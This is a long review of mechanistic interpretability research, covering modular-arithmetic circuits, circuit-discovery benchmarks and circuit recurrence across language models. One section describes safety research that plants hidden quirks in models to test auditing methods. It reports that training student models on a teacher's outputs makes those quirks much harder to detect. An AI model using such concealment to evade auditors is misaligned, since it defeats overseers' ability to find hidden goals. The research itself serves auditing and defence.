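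$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only needs to identify which slice of the pizza contains the average. But when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average falls near the centre, where the slices meet. The score for each candidate is therefore the Clock's score multiplied by $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$.

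For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the Clock puts the right answer ahead by 0.38 in both cases. The Pizza's lead is 0.34 for 5 + 4 but only 0.08 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are farther apart on the circle.

The two networks did behave differently:

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance (near 0 if the right answer's logit depends mainly on $a-b$) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
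| Similarity of the logits' sensitivity to the two inputs | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

When the researchers kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy with the first circle alone was 32.8%. Using several circles compensates for this, because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another.

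Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms as width and attention strength varied. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not use circles. If these findings were right, networks trained on identical data could differ in their algorithms as well as in the frequencies they used.

### Two complete explanations of the same networks

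Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated Chughtai's experiments on $S_5$ with the same architecture. They also reported completely reverse-engineering the networks, but found a different algorithm.

In their account, each neuron helps to answer a simple question about where a card goes. One example is whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place $i$, and the second shuffle takes whichever card is in place $j$ and moves it to place 1. The card from place 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when $i=j$. The neuron receives a number from each shuffle:

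| Place ($i$ or $j$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the first shuffle, given $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number from the second shuffle, given $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers add up to $2(i-j)$, which is zero only when the places match. But ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron outputs zero both when the places match and when $i$ is less than $j$. A second neuron with the signs reversed fixes this, because both neurons output zero together only when the places match. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together their results identify the combined shuffle.

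A coset is the set of shuffles made by following every shuffle in a subgroup, a smaller group inside the main one, with the same extra shuffle. For example, the 24 shuffles that leave the card in place 5 where it is form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives a coset, the 24 shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and found that most neurons received nearly the same input value for every shuffle in a coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern lowered accuracy in only two networks, and by no more than two percentage points.

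Chughtai's explanation had also passed its ablation tests, which was possible because the two accounts involve nearly the same parts of the network. For the standard representation, the trace of a shuffle's matrix is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, minus one. The trace for $abc^{-1}$ is therefore the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. A network that tracks where each card goes would score candidates by the same count. Stander and colleagues proved more generally that patterns constant on cosets can be concentrated in a few representations. Removing those representations also destroys the coset information, so the ablation can't distinguish the two algorithms.

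The researchers needed a test that could distinguish between the accounts. If pairs of neurons work together to detect a match, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should lower the loss, because each neuron could then detect a match alone. When they made this replacement in the trained networks, the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

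Chughtai and colleagues had also recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ almost exactly from the neurons' activations. Like a successful probe, this shows that the information is present, but not that the network multiplied matrices to get it. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the even/odd representation, where each matrix is a single number. Their account is better supported because it explains individual neurons and passed a test whose result the other account did not predict. It also fits a 2022 finding by Power and colleagues, who plotted the output weights of an $S_5$ network and saw clusters that matched cosets.

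Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They used formal verification, which tests an explanation by trying to use it to prove facts about the network. Later work credits them with reconciling the accounts.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

By 2024, the accounts of modular addition used waves and the best account of shuffling used cosets. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that these are versions of the same thing. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

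Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, and a wave can do the same. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, so a neuron that follows the wave sorts numbers into exact cosets. Because 67 is prime, the wave never repeats exactly modulo 67, but it still has similar values for the numbers within certain sets, which McCracken and colleagues called approximate cosets. A neuron is active on one of these sets, and the right answer is where the sets for neurons with different frequencies overlap.

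The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random and

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer modulo $n$ beats every other by more than $\delta m$. With $n=113$, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead of more than 0.6. Nanda's networks used between three and five. As the theory predicts, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$ when McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a wide range of moduli. When $n$ was 66, the networks also favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

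These results cover networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, so they provide much broader evidence than a single network could. But the unifying idea is very permissive. A wave is positive for about half of its cycle, so an approximate coset can include about half of all the numbers. The researchers proved that any first-layer ReLU neuron with a wave-shaped input is active on an approximate coset, so much of the description holds automatically once the neurons follow waves. The Clock and the Pizza both fit this description, but they may still compute the answer in different ways.

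Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces this to a handful. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for all groups, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander's results for permutations.

### The missing Clock

Some of the same researchers then asked whether the Clock and the Pizza really differ. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked just after attention, where the two accounts diverge. The combined inputs should lie on a circle if the network adds angles there, as in the Clock, and fill a disc if it averages points, as in the Pizza.

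They downloaded the networks that Zhong's group had trained. In each network, they took all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and plotted their inputs for every pair of numbers. The plots formed a disc in both networks, including the one that was supposed to use the Clock.

A short proof explains the discs. McCracken's group had found that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to

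$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k a}{p}+\phi\right)+\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k b}{p}+\phi'\right),$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ shift the two waves. If the two shifts are always equal, the inputs form a disc. If they are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's circle is impossible in either case. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts were usually nearly equal with both ordinary and fixed attention. Networks without attention that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus instead. The researchers concluded that the Clock is theoretically plausible but "does not occur naturally in practice".

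That conclusion is persuasive for the networks they studied, but unlike Nanda's, those networks used a modulus of 59, trained on 90% of the pairs instead of 30%, and had much weaker weight decay. The shared disc also doesn't by itself explain why Zhong's two networks scored so differently on distance irrelevance.

Either way, much of Nanda's account still holds, including the key frequencies and the formula for the logits. The new results are also consistent with his group's claim that attention and the MLP layer together add the angles, and with its finding that the neurons' outputs contain the combined angles. They conflict with the group's more specific claim that some attention heads do part of the multiplication before the MLP layer.

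### Multiplication in the wrong coordinates

Networks can also grok multiplication modulo a prime. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta and colleagues reported that these networks use all frequencies about equally, whereas addition networks use only a few. Multiplication networks therefore seemed to use a different and messier algorithm.

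Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced the apparent disorder to the method of analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one particular number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. If a network arranges numbers by exponent, its waves will look scrambled in the usual order but smooth when the numbers are sorted by exponent.

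Nguyen trained a transformer like Nanda's to multiply modulo 113 and analysed it in both orders:

| Measure | Usual order | Ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with more than 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Concentration of the embedding's frequencies (0 = evenly spread) | 0.07 | 0.58 |

Reordering the numbers doesn't change the network, so the apparent complexity came entirely from the analysis. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that, if zero is left out, multiplying modulo $p$ is the same task as adding modulo $p-1$ for a network that receives numbers only as arbitrary symbols. This equivalence was a strong reason to try the second order.

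The new account also has gaps. Nguyen found the mechanism for ten primes, but in only about 80% of random seeds, and the paper doesn't describe what the other networks do. It relies on patterns in the weights and activations and includes no ablations. The $S_5$ dispute showed that such patterns can easily fit more than one algorithm.

### Known answers and known mechanisms

Anyone can calculate $a+b$ modulo $p$, but how these networks do it is only partly known, even though researchers have often treated them as cases where the correct explanation is known. A new method for finding features can reasonably be checked against the key frequencies, which several groups have confirmed and whose removal ruins the network's performance. A method that claims to find where a network combines two numbers can't be checked this way, because researchers still disagree about that step. A claim to have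 "fully" explained a network doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct, since Chughtai's and Stander's groups each described their differing accounts of the same kind of network as complete.

How universal the networks look depends on what one compares:

| What one compares | Same across networks? |
|---|---|
| Use of waves or cosets that match the structure of the task | Nearly always, though Zhong's group found non-circular solutions and Nguyen's account fails for some seeds |
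| Shape of the combined inputs in the first layer | A disc in most designs tested, a torus in one |
| Particular frequencies or representations | No, they vary with the random seed |

The description in the first row also applies to quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in an image-generating model that learned to add from pictures, and other researchers have reported them in pretrained language models. But a broader description predicts less. An engineer who knows only that a network will use some set of waves must still examine that network to find out which neurons to edit.

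The mathematics of the task may be a better source of ground truth. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated which directions a network's embeddings should end up using on a group task. They called these directions the right subspace, which consists of complete representations that together can tell every member of the group apart. The calculation needs only the group's multiplication table, so the researchers could make their predictions before training and then test them.

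If grokking is a search for these directions, a network that starts with them should have no delay. Restricting the embeddings to the right subspace cut the median time to grok $S_5$ from 64,050 steps to 150, while a random subspace of the same size did not help. The researchers also restricted networks to representations that confuse some shuffles with others, and calculated the highest accuracy such networks could reach. In one version on $S_5$, the maximum was 149 correct answers out of 8,640, and the networks from all ten random seeds reached it.

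The theory left two equally small options for $S_5$, and under ordinary training all 20 networks favoured the same one, the representation behind Stander's coset circuit. This result is more uniform than Chughtai's across 50 seeds, though the two studies trained their networks differently. The match was also looser than in the controlled tests. Eight of the 20 networks generalised fully with only 33–58% of their embedding in the predicted subspace. The method also requires a task with a known algebraic structure because, as Jeong and colleagues note, the right subspace is otherwise undefined.

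## How tools, teaching and benchmarks made a few models standard

Language tasks lack the algebraic structure that let Jeong's group predict what a network should learn, so researchers have usually checked a new explanation or method against earlier findings about the same model. At first they chose these models mainly because they were free to download and needed little computing power. Each published result also gave the next group something to compare with.

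### Shared tools

Lucid, a software library that OpenAI's researchers helped maintain, let anyone generate feature visualizations. But visualizing neurons one by one was tedious, and covering a whole network could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. In 2020, OpenAI published the finished images for a small set of vision networks on its Microscope website and compared these networks to the "model organisms" that biologists study.

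Microscope gave every neuron its own link. If someone claimed that a car detector in InceptionV1 was built from a wheel detector and a window detector, readers could look at all three within seconds. OpenAI said this speed helped its own team discover unexpected features, such as high-low frequency detectors. The links also showed which of five versions of InceptionV1 a researcher meant.

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, made similar work easier for language models. It loads a model's published weights and lets the user read or replace its internal activations. Nanda designed it mainly around models like GPT-2, but it also supports larger ones. For example, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used it to repeat an earlier study on GPT-2 small and Pythia, then extended the study to Llama 3.1 8B.

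Tasks can be harder than tools to move to a new model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) used the name task with both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, but the greater-than task only with GPT-2 small, because Llama 3 splits text into tokens in a way that doesn't fit that task.

Researchers also released trained sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and later for Google's Gemma models. Other groups could then use the method without training their own, the step that takes the most computation.

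### What newcomers learn to study

*An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* is for people intimidated by the number of papers. Such reading lists have presented the curve-detector work on InceptionV1 as a gold standard, and the name circuit in GPT-2 small as an unusually detailed example from a language model. Lists of open problems included projects such as hand-coding more of InceptionV1's circuits, but they also encouraged newcomers to try the same methods on newer vision networks.

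*Model Selection Guide*, an undated page on a personal teaching site, recommends GPT-2 small for four of its seven goals, including learning the basics and research on sparse autoencoders. It notes that the model is fast, has many tutorials and runs on an ordinary processor. It recommends Pythia for "serious research".

These are good reasons to practise on GPT-2 small, but not evidence that it resembles other models. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to guinea pigs and white mice, and states that well-tested experiments on it "can be easily transferred to most LLMs" because its architecture is representative. A shared architecture makes it plausible that results transfer, but researchers still have to test whether they do.

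Nobody seems to have counted how often mechanistic interpretability papers study each model. The nearest count is in *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviewed 337 papers on the syntactic abilities of transformers. BERT alone accounted for 30% of more than 3,000 results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. The review attributes this to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions.

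*Modelpedia* (2026), which covers a wider field, used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It found that the Llama, GPT and Mistral families received the most attention. Its GPT category includes closed models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect, so it doesn't show GPT-2 small's share.

### Published circuits as answer keys

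Convenience turned into authority when researchers began to grade new methods by whether they recovered a published circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, set the pattern. They wanted to automate the slowest part of circuit research, the long series of patching experiments. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats a model as a graph of components and connections:

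1. Start with the whole graph $G$ as the candidate circuit $H$.
2. Working backwards from the output, take one connection and replace what it carries with its value from an altered prompt. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Remove the connection permanently if this hardly moves the predictions further from the full model's, that is, if
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$
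4. Repeat for every remaining connection.

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. To grade the result, Conmy and colleagues took circuits that people had traced by hand and asked of each connection whether it belonged to the published circuit $K$. They calculated

$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{|H\cap K|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{|H\setminus K|}{|G\setminus K|}.$$

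Varying $\tau$ traces a curve of one rate against the other. The area under this curve is 1 for a method that reproduces the published circuit perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing. "Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two older methods. Subnetwork Probing learns which components it can switch off, and HISP ranks components by their estimated importance.

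| Published circuit | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Greater-than task, GPT-2 small | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Completing Python documentation, a four-layer attention-only transformer | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The ranking depended on the metric the methods optimised. When they used the difference between the two names' logits instead of KL divergence, ACDC's score on the name task fell to 0.59, below those of the other two methods.

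When a method finds a connection that the model uses but the earlier researchers missed, the grading counts it as a false positive, so a method that misses it too scores better. On the name task, for instance, ACDC at a low threshold kept heads 9.2 and 11.11, which are not in the published circuit. Conmy and colleagues described the additional heads as extraneous, but the test can't show whether ACDC was wrong to include them or Wang and colleagues had missed them. Wang and colleagues' own completeness test had shown that something was missing. On the Python task, ACDC found a head that was not in the answer key but that the circuit's discoverers had later added to improve performance.

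An answer key can also include too many connections. Wang's group had published a diagram of how classes of heads connect. Conmy and colleagues converted it into 1,041 connections by linking every head in one class to every head in the next and adding all the connections to MLP layers. Some of these connections probably do nothing.

Extra connections in the key can distort a method's score more than missing ones. GPT-2 small has 32,923 connections in this graph. If the key omitted 100 real ones, a perfect method would have a false-positive rate of 0.3%. If it included 100 that were not real, a perfect method would recover only 90% of the key.

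The published circuit for the Python task is a poor answer key. The full model favoured the right answer by an average of 0.48 logits, but the published circuit, with 37 connections, favoured a wrong answer by 1.6. ACDC found a 98-connection circuit that favoured the right answer by 0.32. At least 61 of that circuit's connections would count as errors when scored against the published circuit, even though it did the task far better.

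Conmy and colleagues warned that the "ground-truth" circuits they compared ACDC's results against were not completely reliable. They also ran a test that needed no reference circuit, which measured how closely circuits of different sizes matched a two-layer model on repeated sequences. Later work often used the same reference circuits without repeating the warning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, says that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for the name and greater-than tasks. In the greater-than run that Conmy's group highlighted, ACDC found 68 connections, while the reference circuit has 262. Those 68 covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

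Researchers still check new methods against known circuits. *IBCircuit* (2026) first tests whether its method reproduces earlier circuits in GPT-2, which it calls "a classical model". *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six methods against Wang's classes of heads in GPT-2 small, partly because that was the only model size at which all six ran comfortably. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines a newer question, whether circuits also explain a model's mistakes, but it too uses the name and Python tasks. GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on the name task, so the researchers had to run 100,000 test prompts to collect 884 errors.

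When a new method's results differ from a published account, the difference is hard to interpret. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a newer method, which replaces MLP layers with learned features, to the greater-than task. It found features that promote later years, as the published account would suggest. But some of them promoted the same years whatever the start year was, unlike the neurons that Hanna's group had described. Goodfire had selected its features using a single prompt, which may explain part of the difference. The company took the matches as support for the method and the differences as a hint that the method breaks the computation down in another way. Neither the matches nor the differences could show which description is closer to what the model does.

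Another difficulty is that AI agents may have read the published answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* includes a response in which Claude, Anthropic's model, names Wang's paper and lists the main classes of head from memory, though it gets at least one wrong, placing the previous-token heads' attention at the end of the sentence. *The Story is Not the Science* uses both the name circuit and modular addition as replication tasks for agents, so a good result there could partly reflect recall.

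### Networks built around a known circuit

One way to get a reliable answer key for a benchmark is to choose the circuit before building the network. Tracr, a tool from DeepMind, translates a short program directly into transformer weights. The network's workings are therefore known, but unlike typical trained transformers, it has mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition.

Even when the correct circuit is known, a method's score depends on the test. ACDC recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. When it used activations from other inputs, it scored 0.68 on one and 0.20 on the other. Activations from other inputs can't reveal the parts of a circuit that depend only on token positions unless researchers scramble the positions, as Conmy's group did. The same limitation applied to the compiled transformers that Miller's group tested.

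In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to particular heads or MLP layers. During training, they patched those components with values from other inputs and rewarded the network for giving the answer the program would give after the same swap. They also patched the unassigned components and penalised any change in the answer. Without this penalty, the unassigned components still affected the output.

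The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the name circuit. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing on the 16 networks used in the main comparison, although the two had scored similarly on the hand-traced circuits. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a faster method, did about as well as ACDC. It estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes.

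But the way the researchers made these networks may have influenced the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained until they followed the programs perfectly. Small gradients would handicap Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients, but not ACDC. The researchers present InterpBench as a minimum standard, meaning that a method that fails on it can't be trusted on large models. But a method that failed only because of the unusually small gradients might still work on an ordinary network.

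### MIB: several models and no hand-traced key

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a broader benchmark. They included the name task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had not. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. This table shows how often each gave the right answer:

| Model | Name task | Questions about colours | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science | Hard science |
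|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |

GPT-2 small does only a few things well. It is poor at arithmetic, for example, so there is little point in looking for its arithmetic circuit. A field that relies on this model will mostly learn about the few tasks it can do.

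For circuits in these four models, MIB doesn't compare a method's answer with a published circuit. It measures how well the method's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour at many sizes. If $m$ is the logit gap between two answers, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

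The researchers calculate this for circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the connections, from 0.1% to 100%, and combine the results as

$$\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A score of 0 means that the circuit matches the model at every size. Circuits that overshoot lose points as well, which avoids rewarding a circuit for outperforming the model. Mueller and colleagues also included InterpBench's name-task network, where they could score recovery of the true circuit directly:

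| Method | GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Qwen 2.5 (0 is best) | Known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

All three columns are for the name task. Patching each connection separately was the best method on GPT-2 small, mediocre on Qwen, and worse than random at finding the known circuit. Anyone who had tested only GPT-2 small would have recommended it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that, because the method is slow, they may have used too few examples, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several.

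MIB still relies partly on earlier findings about GPT-2 small. Its second track tests methods for finding where a model stores a given piece of information. For the name task, the track's first experiments looked only at heads that Wang's group had identified in GPT-2 small, although later entrants may look elsewhere.

### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Safety researchers also train models to have a particular hidden behaviour, such as giving clues about a secret word, to test whether their methods can uncover it. They call these models "model organisms" too, but here the term means a model with a deliberately planted trait. The researchers know which behaviour a method should find because they planted it, but they don't know the mechanism behind it.

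Several methods have done well on such tests. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much of that success comes from the way researchers plant the behaviour. They trained small models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They used seven training methods for each quirk and produced 61 models.

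The usual approach is to train a finished model further on conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it. In the most realistic alternative, the researchers added the quirk during a stage of the model's original training in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk.

A strong quirk might simply be easier to notice, so the researchers adjusted the training until different versions showed the same quirk about equally often. They then tried four methods. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These are its average success rates:

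| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training as part of the original process | 10.8% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learning from a teacher trained on pairs of responses | 5.6% |

The training method made a large difference even when the models behaved alike. The researchers suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a recognisable trace in the model. A student model trained on its teacher's more ordinary responses may not pick up that trace.

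Training students on a teacher's outputs makes the tests harder with little effort. It cut the oracle's average success rate from 41.1% to 16.3%. Mixing in unrelated training data was less dependable, although earlier work had found that it hides a behaviour better. Of eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing lowered its accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk and the underlying model. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, at least for the cake quirk, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences.

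The methods also worked best when they could compare the altered model with the original, which an auditor of a production system may not have. The study's models are small and their quirks harmless, so it can't show how hard a large deceptive model would be to interpret. It does show that success on models trained one way is weak evidence of success on models trained another way. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use several training methods and match the models on how strongly they express the behaviour.

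### What laboratory organisms gained and lost

Biologists have had longer to learn the drawbacks of standardisation. In *Lords of the Fly* (1994), the historian Robert Kohler describes how Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University turned the fruit fly into a standard instrument for mapping genes. The group bred flies that gave consistent results and shared them freely, so laboratories could build on each other's maps.

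Standard networks are even easier to share than strains of flies, because every copy of GPT-2 small has identical weights. Two groups that disagree about attention head 10.7 know they are examining the same head. But GPT-2 small is a single trained network, so downloading it again doesn't provide a second example, as another fly from the same strain would.

In *What's So Special about Model Organisms?* (2011), Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli distinguish model organisms from other animals and plants used in experiments. Researchers expect a model organism to represent a much wider range of species, and they support work on it with shared stocks, databases and a large community. Those resources make the next study easier whether or not the organism is representative. TransformerLens and ready-made sparse autoencoders likewise make a few language models easier to study.

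The biologist Jessica Bolker warned in *Model Systems in Developmental Biology* (1995) that the traits that make a species convenient to study can also make it unusual. Developmental biologists prefer animals that grow quickly and predictably in a laboratory, and may therefore underestimate how much the environment affects development in other species. GPT-2 small has a similar drawback. It is small enough for researchers to test every attention head, but too small to do most of the tasks in MIB.

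## Whether circuits found in GPT-2 small recur in other language models

Whether another model has the same circuit as GPT-2 small depends on how closely the two must match. The strictest standard requires the same individual heads, with the same attention patterns at about the same depth. A looser standard requires only the same types of head, such as name movers and S-inhibition heads, anywhere in the model. The loosest requires only the same algorithm, such as ruling out the repeated name and copying the other one.

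Whether a circuit counts as recurring in another model can depend on the standard used. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code-writing models on two programming languages. Both models had circuitry for the same programming concepts, but they processed those concepts in different layers and built up the circuits differently.

### Retraining GPT-2 small from new seeds

A finding has the best chance of recurring when only the random seed changes. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of GPT-2 small from scratch, and 50 copies of each of many smaller designs with two, four or eight layers. They compared each head's attention patterns on a set of prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another copy, and kept the highest similarity score. A score of 1 means the other copy has a head with identical patterns.

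Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, and longer prompts lowered them. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's output than others in the same layer. Stability depended partly on training, since applying weight decay differently made the heads considerably more alike.

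The induction and S-inhibition heads in the name circuit are in layers 5 to 8 of GPT-2 small's 12, roughly where this study's results would lead us to expect the most variation. Bali and colleagues did not trace the name circuit in their copies, so their results don't show whether a retrained GPT-2 small would solve the task with the same types of head.

### The name circuit in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for the types of attention head and the algorithm found in GPT-2 small. They used the Pythia models because the developers had released 154 snapshots of each, taken over 300 billion tokens of training. They found circuits for four tasks, including the name and greater-than tasks, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80%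 of the model's performance.

The roles of individual heads changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9, which promoted the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this behaviour late in training just as head 11.0 was gaining it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

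To test whether the algorithm changed as well, the researchers divided the name circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, which inform the name movers, which then affect the logits together with copy-suppression heads. They used path patching to score each step:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of removing the expected types of head}}{\text{effect of removing every head that feeds the same step}}.$$

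If an unknown mechanism took over a step, that step's score would fall. Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed fairly level in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. This is good evidence for a stable algorithm in the last two steps, but the evidence for the earliest step is weaker because any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score counted as the expected type.

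The S-inhibition heads still sent a position signal, although Pythia, unlike GPT-2, does not add position vectors to the residual stream. Unlike GPT-2 small's circuit, the circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model had no duplicate-token heads, though those in the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the right name's logit in GPT-2 small, helped Pythia predict the right name. By the time they act, Pythia is already predicting both names, and they suppress the one that has appeared more often.

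Circuits in larger models had more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for the name task and 0.9 for greater-than. All of these models had the same training data and nearly the same design, so the study is a much better test of the effect of size than of transfer between model families. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may be solvable by a wider range of algorithms.

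### Three models from different families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the name task on three models that each use about a billion parameters at a time. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total, but its MLP layers are divided into 64 "experts", and each token uses only eight of them. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top prediction:

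| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token (change in points) | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. For comparison, Xu removed random heads from the same layers ten times. The S-inhibition results in Pythia and OLMo and the name-mover result in OLMoE were well outside the usual range for random heads. OLMo's name-mover result was not, because removing random heads there caused an average drop of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

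Accuracy also did not capture the full effect of removing heads. OLMoE scores the right name above the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but often ranks some other word above both. Removing its S-inhibition heads did not change accuracy but reduced the logit gap between the names from 3.95 to 0.95.

The results for Pythia seem to contradict those of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy-suppression heads account for most of the direct effect on the answer. Self-repair could explain the difference, because path patching holds the other heads fixed, while Xu's ablation lets them compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The name movers probably do contribute, since removing them along with the S-inhibition heads lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

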